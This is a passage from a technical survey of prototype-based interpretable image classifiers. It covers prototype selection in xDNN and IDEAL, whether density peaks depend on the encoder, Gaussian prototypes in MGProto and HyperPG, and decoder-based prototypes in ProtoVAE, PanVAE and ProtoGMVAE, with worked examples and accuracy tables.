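| EuroSAT | 82.76% | 85.24% | 91.43% | 95.17% |
| Caltech-101 | 89.42% | 94.61% | 94.46% | 96.26% |

xDNN's rule beat random selection by between 0.4 and 5.2 points. The k-means centres did better on three of the four datasets, but they generally have no image to show. Using the real image nearest to each centre reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.04%. A vote among the nine nearest prototypes brought it back to 95.34%, at the price of an explanation with nine images.

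Random selection does so well partly because there are so many prototypes. Angelov and colleagues usually keep one for every ten training images, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10. A user can look at the nearest few prototypes for a decision but could hardly review the whole set.

The encoder mattered more than the selection method. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the best result by 16.61 points for VGG-16 but only 2.94 for the vision transformer. After fine-tuning, the selection method made little difference. Random images gave 98.56%, xDNN's rule 98.00% and k-means 98.53%. Angelov and colleagues explain that fine-tuning gathers each class so tightly that almost any member can represent it. If so, a density peak in a fine-tuned space is no more useful for classification than a random image.

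Fine-tuning also made the encoder less general. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 with xDNN's rule from 76.24% to 64.55%. In another test, coloured squares were added to the training photographs of some bird species, so that a network could learn the square instead of the bird. With k-means prototypes, the frozen vision transformer scored 14.1 points higher than the fine-tuned one on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The advantage was much smaller for two older encoders, and they had none when the prototypes were real images.

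A frozen encoder also makes it easy to add classes, because adding prototypes doesn't change the existing ones. When CIFAR-100 classes were added ten at a time, IDEAL reached 82.20% accuracy with a large vision transformer, against 65.86% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Part of that lead probably comes from the encoder, since IDEAL reached 69.93% with an older encoder.

*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) applies the same approach to a medical foundation model trained on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of images from inside the digestive tract. The method cuts each image into 196 patches, encodes them with the frozen model and clusters the patches of each class into 5 to 15 prototypes. The user sees each prototype as its nearest real patch. The method then describes similarities as "low", "medium" or "high" in rules such as "IF similarity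 to this abnormal prototype is high and to this normal prototype is low, THEN abnormal". For one dataset, the method used 35 rules, none with more than six conditions.

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis compared this medical encoder with one of the same design trained on general photographs. On Kvasir-v2, a set of endoscopy images, the rules scored 0.99 with the medical encoder and 0.93 with the general one. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier without readable rules, scored 0.99 with both encoders. The general encoder's output evidently contained the information needed for the diagnosis, but not in a form that a few prototypes could capture. The researchers have not yet tested the rules with clinicians.

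### Whether a density peak is a typical case

The argument for choosing prototypes at density peaks is that an image with many close neighbours represents many others. But which images are neighbours depends on the encoder. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) passed 90,000 photographs from 300 classes through one trained network and looked for density peaks at different layers.

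| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | One, with simple patterns such as dots and blobs at its centre |
| 97 to 142 | Two, mostly animals and mostly man-made objects |
| 153 (last) | Approximately one per class |

Depending on the layer, a "typical" image could thus be a dark photograph, a blob on a plain background or a good example of a dog breed. At layer 34, one image was among the near neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 photographs. It was central by any count of neighbours, but it would be a poor prototype for almost any class.

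The peaks can move even if the encoding loses no information. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the standard formula for how an invertible map f changes a density. The new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches space around x. On the line, multiplying all distances to the left of 5 by ten would spread the class A examples at 0, 1 and 2 over 20 units, and the pair at 8 and 9 would become the denser group. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable map can make the density flat, which removes every peak. They study rejecting inputs with low density, but the argument applies equally to choosing inputs with high density.

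High dimensions further weaken the link between peaks and typical cases. Le Lan and Dinh note that the density of a standard bell curve in n dimensions is highest at its centre, but most samples are about √n away from it. With 4,096 dimensions that distance is 64, so hardly any samples fall near the peak. An image may therefore be unusual because it is close to the centre of its class.

Angelov and Soares accept that the density peaks depend on the encoder, and they treat the encoder's layer as defining the data space. IDEAL takes the same approach with stronger encoders, which makes the peaks more useful for classification, but the peaks still depend on the encoder just as much.

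Vasconcellos and colleagues retrain the encoder. They argue that training for classification pulls each class towards a single point, whereas prototypes need several separate peaks to show how varied the class is. Their training loss for an encoded image x is

(1 − α) · MSE(x, y) + α / (MSE(x, z) + ε)

where MSE is the mean squared difference, y is the nearest prototype of the correct class, z is the nearest prototype of any other class, α balances the two terms and ε prevents division by zero. The loss pulls images towards several prototypes instead of one class centre. In the best result on four medical datasets, accuracy was 95.01% with 43 prototypes, a reduction of 98.38% in their number. The short list is easier to inspect, but the peaks are now partly a product of the method, because training gathers images around prototypes that it has already chosen.

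Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality*, argue that how typical an image is depends on the dataset and should not vary with the encoder. They train an encoder that places images in a disc whose geometry makes points near the centre close to all others. Images that resemble many others settle near the centre. To check this, they aligned some images with the average picture of their class and found that these moved inwards. But this test treats an image as typical if its pixels are close to the average, which is another choice about what counts as similar.

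Rare cases are a separate problem that a better density formula doesn't solve. Guo and colleagues describe a common estimate based on the distance r from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. In one dimension it is k/(2nr) for n examples. For class A with k = 2, the estimate is 0.2 at 1, 0.1 at 0 and 2, and about 0.03 at 8 and 9. The peak at 1 is in the middle of the larger clump, which is an improvement on xDNN's formula. The pair at 8 and 9 has no peak, because the second-nearest neighbour of each is in the larger clump. With k = 1, all five estimates are equal, so there is no peak.

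Larger datasets have a form of the same problem. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) warns that some peaks are accidents of a finite sample. Doimo and colleagues therefore merge a peak with its neighbour unless it rises clearly above the dip between them. The test is sensible, but a peak formed by a few images of a rare form of a disease could fail it as easily as an accidental one. The offline version of xDNN can also remove small clusters that overlap with larger ones.

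The original xDNN partly addresses rare cases, since its rule also turns images of unusually low density into prototypes. But this catches a rare case only if it is farther from the class average than every existing prototype. A rare case at a moderate distance joins the nearest cloud. Bien and Tibshirani's covering method deals with rare cases more directly, because an isolated example can get its own prototype.

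## Prototypes as Gaussian distributions

A point in latent space has a position but no size, so it can't represent how much a feature varies. If a prototype stands for a bird's throat, the point doesn't show whether every bird of the species has a red throat or throats range from red to grey. ProtoPNet uses the same similarity formula for every prototype, so a patch at a given distance from the prototype gets the same score in both cases. The balls used by Ma and colleagues have a size, but every patch inside a ball gets the same score.

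A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has a centre μ and a spread σ. In one dimension, its height at x is

N(x; μ, σ²) = exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

where σ² is the variance. The area under the curve is always 1, so a narrow curve is tall near its centre and almost zero elsewhere, while a wide curve is lower but extends further.

The spread can change a decision. On the line from the earlier sections, suppose a new input is at 7. Class A has a small clump at 8 and 9, centred at 8.5, and class B has examples at 4, 5 and 6, centred at 5. If the prototypes are points, the input goes to class A, because 7 is closer to 8.5 than to 5. But both examples in the clump are within half a unit of its centre, so an input 1.5 units away would be unusual for it. Fitting the variances to the examples gives 0.25 for the clump and 0.67 for class B. With a weight of 0.4 for the clump, which holds two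 of the five class A examples, the heights at 7 are about 0.004 for class A and 0.024 for class B. The input now goes to class B with a probability of 87%. (Two examples are a poor basis for estimating a spread, so the exact figure means little.)

In a space with many dimensions, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. It contains a variance for each dimension and records which dimensions vary together, so a prototype can allow a lot of variation in one direction and very little in another. In their overview of prototype designs, Li and colleagues list this flexibility as an advantage of Gaussian prototypes, but note that a full covariance matrix is demanding to learn. With 64 dimensions, the centre takes 64 numbers and the covariance matrix another 2,080.

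### From patches to class probabilities

MGProto, the network of Wang and colleagues (2023), gives each class ten Gaussian prototypes. It classifies an image in five steps.

1. The encoder turns the image into a 14-by-14 grid of cells, each a list of 64 numbers.
2. For each prototype, the network computes the height of the bell curve at all 196 cells. The result is a likelihood map, the counterpart of ProtoPNet's similarity map.
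3. It keeps only the highest value in each map.
4. For each class, it multiplies the ten values by ten mixture weights, which add up to 1, and sums them. Wang and colleagues treat this sum as p(x|c), the density of image x within class c.
5. Bayes' rule turns the densities into probabilities. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class c is p(x|c) divided by the sum of the densities for all classes.

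Each class's density depends only on its own ten prototypes, whereas ProtoPNet's final layer connects every prototype to every class. Other classes still affect the prediction in the last step, because one of them may fit the image better.

Let class A have the density 0.6 N(1, 1) + 0.4 N(8.5, 1) on the real line and class B the density N(5, 1), with the two classes equally common. Each input is a single point, so the third step involves no choice.

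| Example | Density for A | Density for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 0.145 | 0.000001 | over 99.9% |
| A at 1 | 0.239 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |
| A at 2 | 0.145 | 0.004 | 97.0% |
| B at 4 | 0.003 | 0.242 | 1.1% |
| B at 5 | 0.0004 | 0.399 | 0.1% |
| B at 6 | 0.007 | 0.242 | 2.8% |
| A at 8 | 0.141 | 0.004 | 96.9% |
| A at 9 | 0.141 | 0.0001 | 99.9% |

All eight examples are now on the correct side, up from five when each class's prototype was its average and six after replacement. Class A's density at its average, 4, is about 1/90 of its density at 1.

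The improvement comes from the second centre for class A, not from the bell curves. All three curves have the same width, so the rule is nearly the same as picking the nearest centre, and picking the nearest of 1, 5 and 8.5 would also classify all eight examples correctly. The mixture weights move the borders only slightly, from 3 to 2.87 and from 6.75 to 7.01.

### Fitting the curves

Training alternates between the encoder and the prototypes. While the encoder learns, the prototypes stay fixed. The encoder's loss combines the classification error with an auxiliary term that pulls the average of an image's features towards a learned representation of its class. Then the encoder stays fixed while the prototypes adapt to the encoded patches. Unlike in ProtoPNet, the classification error therefore never moves a prototype directly.

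A single training batch contains too few images of any one species to fit ten Gaussians, so MGProto keeps a memory bank, a queue of recent patches for each class. From each training image, it stores the patch nearest to each of the class's ten prototypes. The queue for each bird species holds 800 patches, enough for 80 images at ten patches each, but the dataset has only about 30 training images per species. The queue must therefore include patches from earlier passes, which an older version of the encoder produced. Wang and colleagues found that an overly large memory lowers accuracy for this reason, while a small one holds too few patches for a reliable fit. They discard the memory after training.

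The curves are fitted by expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that repeats two steps.

- The expectation step divides each stored patch among the prototypes of its class. A prototype's share, called its responsibility, is its weight times the height of its curve at the patch, divided by the same quantity summed over all ten prototypes.
- The maximisation step moves each centre to the average of the patches, counting each patch in proportion to the prototype's share of it. The new mixture weight is the prototype's average share.

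For class A on the line, with the variances held at 1, each example at 0, 1 and 2 belongs almost entirely to the curve at 1, and each example at 8 and 9 almost entirely to the curve at 8.5. The averages are again 1 and 8.5, and the weights are 3/5 and 2/5, so the algorithm has nothing left to change. But if both curves start at 4, they fit every example equally well, so both centres stay at the class average and the second prototype adds nothing.

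Wang and colleagues observed such redundant prototypes with the standard algorithm, so they changed the maximisation step. Their version maximises the usual fit to the stored patches minus

1/(M(M − 1)) × Σ exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²)

where M is the number of prototypes in the class and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different centres. The penalty is largest when centres coincide and fades as they move apart. No formula gives the best centres any more, so MGProto moves them by gradient descent. About three rounds of the two steps are enough each time, because the memory changes only gradually.

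On birds, the penalty raised the average distance between prototypes of the same class from 0.048 to 0.146, and accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.1%. On cars, the distance rose from 0.081 to 0.158 and accuracy from 86.8% to 88.7%.

### Why replacement does little harm

After training, MGProto replaces each centre with a real patch, as ProtoPNet does, but this should reduce accuracy less than it does in ProtoPNet, for two reasons.

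One is where the centres are. An MGProto centre, unlike a ProtoPNet prototype, is close to an average of patches, weighted towards those nearby, and the diversity penalty moves it only slightly away from that average. If the patches are tightly clustered, some real patch is likely to be near the middle. On the line, the centres at 1 and 5 are already training examples, and the one at 8.5 moves to 8 or 9. All eight examples are still classified correctly either way.

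The other reason is that a Gaussian curve is flat at the top. In the version of MGProto discussed below, a patch scores 1 at a prototype's centre and 0.992 at a distance of 0.05. ProtoPNet's similarity formula has a sharp peak, and the same displacement lowers the score from 9.2 to about 6.0. The two latent spaces have different scales, so the comparison is rough, but a small displacement clearly matters less under a Gaussian.

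As the previous section explained, most samples from a Gaussian in many dimensions are far from its centre. Replacing patches with their average is therefore harmless only if the encoder has placed them close together.

### Removing prototypes with small weights

The mixture weights are also useful for choosing which prototypes to remove. Wang and colleagues keep only the prototypes with the largest weights in each class.

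| Prototypes kept | Accuracy on birds, ResNet34 | Accuracy on birds, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (all) | 81.1% | 82.0% |
| 1,600 | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| 800 | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| 400 | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| 200 (one per species) | 80.1% | 80.9% |

With ResNet34, ProtoPNet's rule for detecting background prototypes would have removed only 3 of the 2,000 prototypes. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, prototypes with large weights are in dense regions and match parts of the bird, while those that match the background tend to have small weights.

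A small weight can also belong to a rare but genuine form of the class. If class A on the line could keep only one curve, it would lose the one at 8.5, and the examples at 8 and 9 would be classified as class B. Average accuracy held up after such pruning in the bird results, but it can do so even when accuracy drops on a few unusual images.

### Accuracy and interpretability scores

Wang and colleagues tested MGProto on uncropped photographs of birds and dogs, and averaged each bird result over five runs. The fourth column gives the best result among the other prototype networks they compared.

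| Data and encoder | No prototypes | ProtoPNet | Best other prototype network | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Birds, DenseNet161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Dogs, ResNet34 | 81.1% | 73.4% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Dogs, VGG16 | 75.6% | 70.7% | 75.8% | 75.0% |

MGProto was more accurate than the same encoder without prototypes for all seven encoders on birds and five of the seven on dogs. On uncropped car photographs, it reached 88.7% accuracy, against 86.6% for the best of the earlier networks. Its lead was smaller on cropped photographs, at 91.5% against 90.9%.

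Part of the advantage comes from the auxiliary loss. Without it, accuracy on birds with ResNet34 was 79.6%, still 1.8 points above the best competitor. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using distributions, because MGProto also differs from ProtoPNet in its grid, its final layer and how it learns prototypes.

Wang and colleagues also scored the prototypes themselves, using bird photographs with labelled parts and outlines and a VGG19 encoder.

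| Measure | Better if | ProtoPNet | Best other network | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: a prototype responds to the same part in different images | higher | 45.3% | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| Stability: the part stays the same when noise is added | higher | 42.2% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Response outside the bird relative to inside | lower | 37.3% | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Deletion score: how much probability the predicted class keeps as activated pixels are erased | lower | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.5% |

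The gain in consistency was large, but stability was hardly better than in earlier networks. Stability fell from 65.9% at the start of training to 46.1% by the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder, pretrained on general photographs, was quite robust to noise before training on birds began.

These measures don't show whether the ten prototypes of a species differ from one another, so ten prototypes that all respond to the head could be perfectly consistent. *Diverse by Design* (2026) proposes measures that would detect this. One counts the labelled parts with at least one prototype, and another falls when prototypes cover overlapping regions or concentrate on a few parts. The diversity penalty in MGProto spreads the centres in latent space, but this doesn't guarantee that the prototypes cover different parts of a bird.

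### How far the class score is a density

The 2023 paper describes a covariance matrix learned for each prototype. The later journal version of MGProto instead fixes the variance at 1/(2π) in every direction. Several of the 2023 accuracies reappear there unchanged as results for fixed curves, so the earlier experiments probably used fixed curves too. With this variance, the factor in front of the exponential cancels and the height of the curve is simply

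exp(−πd²)

where d is the distance from the centre. The peak is 1 in any number of dimensions. That is convenient, because with a variance of 1 the peak in 64 dimensions would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁶.

But MGProto then doesn't learn the spread of its prototypes. A beak that hardly varies and plumage that varies a lot get curves of the same width. The encoder can compensate by squeezing varied plumage into a small region, but a user can't tell from the prototype how much the plumage varies. Wang and colleagues illustrate a prototype's variability by sampling points from its curve and showing the nearest training patches, whose appearance changes gradually with distance from the centre. Because the width is fixed, these patches show how the encoder has arranged the training data, not how much variation the prototype has learned to allow.

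The curves are also very wide compared with the distances between prototypes. The fixed variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.40, while bird prototypes of the same class were 0.146 apart on average. If those prototypes had this variance, a patch at one centre would typically score 0.94 at another, and the class's ten curves would probably merge into one peak. That would explain why the standard algorithm pushed the centres together, since it assigns similar shares of every patch to curves that overlap heavily. The overlap may also be one reason 200 prototypes do nearly as well as 2,000.

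A different problem is that the maximum over grid cells is not a true density over images, because it does not integrate to 1. If an image has only two cells and one is at a prototype's centre, the maximum stays at its peak wherever the other cell is, so in an unbounded latent space the integral over all possible pairs is infinite.

The mixture weights also mean something different in the class score than they do during fitting. During fitting, the prototypes are alternatives, because each stored patch comes from one part of the bird or another. In the class score, each prototype can be matched to a different cell, so an image scores highest when all the parts are present. With the two class A curves, the mixture density is never above 0.24 at any single point, but an image with one cell at 1 and another at 8.5 would score (0.6 + 0.4) × 0.40 = 0.40.

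The scores can still work well for classification. Dividing each score by their sum gives positive numbers that add up to 1, but the model doesn't justify calling them class probabilities. Wang and colleagues also use the total of the class scores to flag inputs unlike the training data, which again requires only a useful score. ProtoFlow, by Carmichael and colleagues, uses Gaussian mixtures in an exactly invertible network, where they do give a density over whole inputs.

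### Designs that learn a spread

One way to obtain a spread is to measure it, as *ProtoSeam* (2026) does. Each class has a single prototype with a learned centre, and the covariance is recalculated from the encoded training examples once per epoch. It is calculated around the examples' average rather than the prototype, because any gap between the two would inflate the result. On the line, the examples at 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.67 around their average, but 4.67 around a prototype at 3. *ProtoSeam* also shows why a classifier might need the spread. If the second half of a network learned only from the prototypes as points, it would receive one input per class, and training would not constrain its behaviour between those points.

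*Dual-VaDE* (2026) gives every prototype its own covariance matrix. It encodes an image twice, once for its spatial content and once for its frequencies. The matrix describes how the two encodings vary together within a prototype, which a single width cannot do. However, a full matrix has many more parameters to estimate.

Networks that use cosine similarity compare only directions, so their latent space is effectively the surface of a hypersphere (a sphere in many dimensions), and they need a different kind of curve. The usual counterpart of a bell curve there is the von Mises-Fisher distribution. Its height is proportional to exp(κ cos θ), where θ is the angle from the prototype's direction and a larger κ means a narrower curve. On this surface d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so MGProto's formula would be the same curve with κ = 2π. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution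 Detection* (2026) represents each class as a mixture of these distributions and adapts the number of prototypes to the class. But all the prototypes share one κ, so individual concepts again have no spread of their own.

HyperPG, which Li and colleagues introduce in their overview, learns a separate spread for each prototype. A HyperPG prototype has an anchor direction, a mean μ and a spread σ. The network computes the cosine similarity between a patch and the anchor, then evaluates a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ at that value. It cuts the Gaussian off at −1 and 1, the limits of cosine similarity, and rescales it so that its area is still 1.

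The score is highest at the anchor if μ is 1, and on a ring around the anchor if μ is between −1 and 1. With μ = 0.6, for example, the ring consists of all directions 53° from the anchor. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary prototypes would need a large mixture to cover such a ring, while HyperPG needs only two extra numbers.

A ring is hard to show to a person, though. With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, a patch at the anchor scores only 0.03% of the maximum, so displaying the training patch nearest to the anchor would be misleading. Showing a patch from the ring is better, but one patch can't represent the whole ring, because two patches on opposite sides both get the maximum score and have a cosine similarity of −0.28 to each other.

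In practice, the rings may be fairly blurred. Li and colleagues found that prototypes trained on bird images learned different means and spreads, with many spreads near 0.4 or 0.5. With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, a patch at the anchor still gets 61% of the maximum score.

Li and colleagues compared HyperPG with ProtoPNet's distance-based prototypes on uncropped photographs, using the transformer Segformer as the encoder. HyperPG raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.5% on birds and from 86.4% to 87.4% on cars, and training took about 200 epochs instead of 490. These gains can't be credited to the spread alone, because HyperPG also switches to cosine similarity, and Willard and colleagues found that this switch by itself improved ProtoPNet.

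Li and colleagues made a larger change by tying the prototypes to concepts that people had named. In their network, HyperPgNet, classes share prototypes for bird attributes or car parts such as wheels and headlights. Its accuracy was 76.5% on birds with 300 prototypes and 88.6% on cars with 180. Adding a loss that discourages prototypes from responding outside the labelled region made them more precise but lowered accuracy to 74.1% on birds and 81.2% on cars.

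The exact shape of the distribution seems to matter less. In HyperPgNet, a Cauchy distribution, which falls off more slowly than a bell curve, gave almost the same accuracy on the bird dataset. Li and colleagues caution that the named concepts dominate training on this dataset and may hide differences between distributions. Their first experiments with mixtures of HyperPG prototypes showed no improvement either.

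## Prototypes turned into images by a trained decoder

Visualizing a Gaussian prototype still requires a nearby training patch, whereas a decoder generates an image directly from the prototype's coordinates. But in a plain autoencoder like that of Li and colleagues, the decoder is trained only on the exact points where the encoder places training images. If a prototype lies anywhere else, the reconstruction error does not constrain its decoded image.

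### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder also trains the decoder on the space around those points. For each image x, the encoder outputs a centre μ and a spread σ in every latent dimension. The network draws a random point from this bell curve, and the decoder turns the point into a picture x̂. The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + KL

The first part is the reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the image's bell curve with a standard one, centred on 0 with a spread of 1, which is called the prior. In each latent dimension it equals

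½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

and is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1.

The two parts of the loss conflict. Reconstruction would be easiest if each image had its own point, far from the others. But the −ln σ² term grows without limit as σ shrinks toward 0, so every image keeps a cloud of some size, and the μ² term keeps the clouds near 0, where they overlap. Where two clouds overlap, the decoder has to produce the same picture for both images. The resulting error is smallest when the images are alike, so training tends to put similar images next to each other.

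Under squared error, the best picture at a latent point is an average of the training images, each weighted by the height of its bell curve there. Suppose every example on the line from the earlier sections has a spread of 0.5. The best picture at 1.5 is then about half the class A image at 1 and half the one at 2, which gives a sensible picture if the two look alike. For the class A prototype left at 3.2 in the first section, the best picture would be 83% the class B image at 4 and 17% the class A image at 2. Replacement would have shown only the image at 2, so the decoder's picture reflects the prototype's position more accurately, although such a mixture may be hard to recognise.

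### ProtoVAE and PanVAE

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) puts five or ten whole-image prototypes per class into the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The network scores an image's latent point against every prototype with ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and a linear layer turns the scores into a class. Everything trains together, without a replacement step.

ProtoVAE centres a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on each prototype. A single standard normal distribution would gather all the classes around one point, where a linear layer could hardly separate them. Training reduces the divergence between an image's encoding and the distribution around each prototype of the correct class, weighted by that prototype's share of the total similarity. This pulls the encoded images toward the prototypes, so the decoder is trained on points near them.

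Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, object that the weight is highest where the divergence is lowest, so the two factors can work against each other. The combined term still seems to penalize images less when they are close to a prototype. For a class with two prototypes √2 apart and ε = 0.0001 in the similarity formula, the distance-dependent part of the penalty is about 0.04 for an image on top of one prototype and 0.25 for an image halfway between them.

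A third term in the loss is meant to keep a class's prototypes from collapsing into one. It subtracts the average of the class's prototypes from each prototype and pushes the resulting vectors toward being perpendicular and of length 1. These vectors add up to zero, so they can't meet both conditions. They come closest when every two prototypes are √2 apart. This spacing rules out collapse, but it is the same whether the class is varied or uniform.

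Gautam and colleagues removed the terms in turn on MNIST, the handwritten digits.

| Loss | Accuracy | Decoded prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.4% | Varied digits |
| Without the orthonormality term | 99.2% | Collapsed to the centre of each class |
| Without the divergence | 58.8% | Unreliable pictures |
| Without both | 98.9% | |

Removing the divergence term can't by itself explain the fall in accuracy to 58.8%, because removing the orthonormality term as well nearly restores accuracy. The orthonormality term may hold the prototypes in a small arrangement while nothing keeps the encoded images near it. A decoder produces a good image of a prototype only if training has placed encoded images around that prototype.

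Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, found that ProtoVAE's prototypes crowd into a small part of their class, and that multiplying the orthonormality term by 100 barely changes them. The fixed distance of √2 would explain why. Their own network, PanVAE, replaces the term with

1/√det(G)

averaged over the classes, where G is the table of inner products between a class's prototypes. The square root is the volume of a slanted box whose edges run from the origin to the prototypes. For two prototypes of lengths a and b at an angle θ, it is ab sin θ. Two perpendicular prototypes of length 1 give a loss of 1, and doubling both lengths reduces it to 0.25. The term has no preferred size, so it pushes outwards until the rest of the loss pushes back.

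For the bag class in FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, Kjærsgaard and colleagues took the 100 images nearest to each of the five prototypes. These images covered 77% of the class with PanVAE and 33% with ProtoVAE. The researchers measured coverage only for this class, and in a two-dimensional projection, which distorts distances. On MNIST, PanVAE's prototypes for the digit 1 included a left-handed version, a right-handed version and a version with a horizontal base.

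The outward push also moved one of its 9s completely away from the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues present this as a way to choose the number of prototypes. They discard any prototype that isn't the most similar one for at least one training image. But a prototype can pass that test with a single unusual image. Blanchard and colleagues found that some PanVAE prototypes on the borders of the clusters represented very few images.

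More varied prototypes can improve accuracy for people who are underrepresented in the training data. In UTK Face, a collection of about 20,000 face photographs, White men make up 23% of the people and Black women 9%. ProtoVAE correctly classified 96.4% of the White men and 91.7% of the Black women, while PanVAE correctly classified 95.2% and 94.9%. Kjærsgaard and colleagues warn that the volume term spreads prototypes over whatever varies most in the pictures, which could easily be the background or the pose. The photographs they used had been cropped and aligned.

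### Prototypes as components of the prior

Blanchard and colleagues think that a separate diversity term doesn't address why prototypes lack variety, and that prototypes will be varied enough if they have to model how the data are distributed. ProtoGMVAE replaces the prior's single Gaussian with a mixture of K equally weighted Gaussians, each of which is a prototype. Prototypes are not assigned to classes in advance. The network processes an image in four steps.

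1. One branch of the encoder outputs K probabilities, q₁ to q_K, that the image belongs to each component.
2. Another branch outputs K bell curves for the image's latent point, one on the assumption that it belongs to component 1, one for component 2 and so on.
3. During training, the decoder draws a picture from a random point of each curve.
4. A linear layer turns the K probabilities into class scores.

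The loss for one image is

Σ qₖ [Rₖ + KLₖ + log(K qₖ)] + E

where Rₖ is the reconstruction error under component k, KLₖ is the divergence between the image's kth bell curve and component k, and E is the classification error. Each component learns its own centre and spread. Summed over k, the logarithm contributes nothing if the image belongs equally to all components and log K if it belongs to only one, so it discourages the network from committing too early. To show prototype k, the decoder draws the centre of component k. Its class can be read from the weights of the linear layer, and one prototype can count towards several classes.

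Suppose the components on the line are at 1, 5 and 8.5, each with a spread of 1. A new input at 7 then has a 71% probability of belonging to the component at 8.5 and a 29% probability of belonging to the one at 5, based on the heights of the curves at that point. These probabilities are easier to read than a list of similarity scores because they add up to 100%.

When ProtoGMVAE classifies an image, however, a neural network produces the probabilities directly from the image, without calculating those heights. Training makes the probabilities partly match the components, because assigning an image to a component that reconstructs it badly increases the training loss, but the classification error also shapes them. So the link between "71% prototype 3" and the picture of prototype 3 is learned, whereas in ProtoVAE the score is by definition a distance from the point that the decoder turns into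 the prototype's image.

Blanchard and colleagues used the same kind of encoder in every accuracy comparison. The column for a network without prototypes comes from Gautam and colleagues. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | No prototypes | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | PanVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 94.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.5% | 85.4% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
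| SVHN | 92.3% | 88.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.0% |

The table probably understates ProtoPNet's accuracy, since Kjærsgaard and colleagues got 98.8% with it on MNIST. Of the three networks with decoders, ProtoGMVAE is the least accurate on every dataset, by as much as 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. Blanchard and colleagues attribute this to its latent space, which places similar-looking images close together even when they belong to different classes.

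The benefit of accepting lower accuracy is clearest in an experiment with odd and even digits. The network had to classify each digit only as odd or even, so each class contained five quite different shapes, in random and unequal proportions. With 20 prototypes, ProtoGMVAE recovered clear images of all ten digits, while most of ProtoVAE's prototypes decoded to abstract shapes. These had gathered at the far ends of the clusters, which helps separate odd from even but leaves the decoder with few images to learn from. A few of ProtoVAE's prototypes were the nearest ones to most of the test images, while the images were spread more evenly across ProtoGMVAE's prototypes.

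The class labels in this experiment don't identify the ten digits, so ProtoGMVAE must have found them from the appearance of the images, as its loss trains it to do. A prototype may therefore reflect a difference that is irrelevant to the decision, such as the difference between a 3 and a 5 when both are classed as odd.

Prototypes also seem sensibly allocated on FashionMNIST. Only six of the 100 prototypes went to trousers, which look much alike and are easy to tell from other clothes. Raising K from 20 to 150 reduced the reconstruction loss from 16.5 to 15.2, while accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 91.6%.

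Two further measures compare pictures pixel by pixel. The average squared difference between a FashionMNIST image and the picture of its closest prototype was 0.0023 with ProtoGMVAE, 0.0071 with PanVAE and 0.0076 with ProtoVAE. The prototypes within a class also varied most with ProtoGMVAE on all four datasets. Both results support the claim that ProtoGMVAE's prototypes cover the data. However, neither measure tests whether the pictures explain the model's decisions, and clustering the raw pixels might do well on both.

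### Pictures with named concepts

Viewers of a decoded picture still have to guess which of its properties matter. Concept bottleneck models instead predict named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then compute the answer from these alone. The names are clear, but they don't show which visual features the network uses to predict "blond hair", and it may be responding to the background.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, use one decoder to turn each prototype into an image and another to turn it into a list of concepts. A segmentation network first cuts the input image into parts, such as the hair and the lips. For each part, the model computes a probability for every prototype from how similar the part's encoding is to the prototype's. It then averages the prototypes' concepts, weighted by these probabilities,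 and rounds each one to yes or no. A final network predicts the answer from the resulting concepts.

A user can print all the prototypes as a table of pictures and concepts. One row for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, pairs a picture of hair with "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". The table can also be read from concepts to pictures, so that examples define each concept. A part counts as brown hair if it looks like one of the prototypes listed under brown hair. If these include several hairstyles, style evidently doesn't matter to the concept.

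The model decodes each prototype's learned numbers into a picture, encodes the picture again and uses only the result in its computation, so a prototype can't carry information that is missing from its picture. The picture might still contain information in a pixel pattern that a person wouldn't notice. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each picture with the most similar real image part and freezes it.

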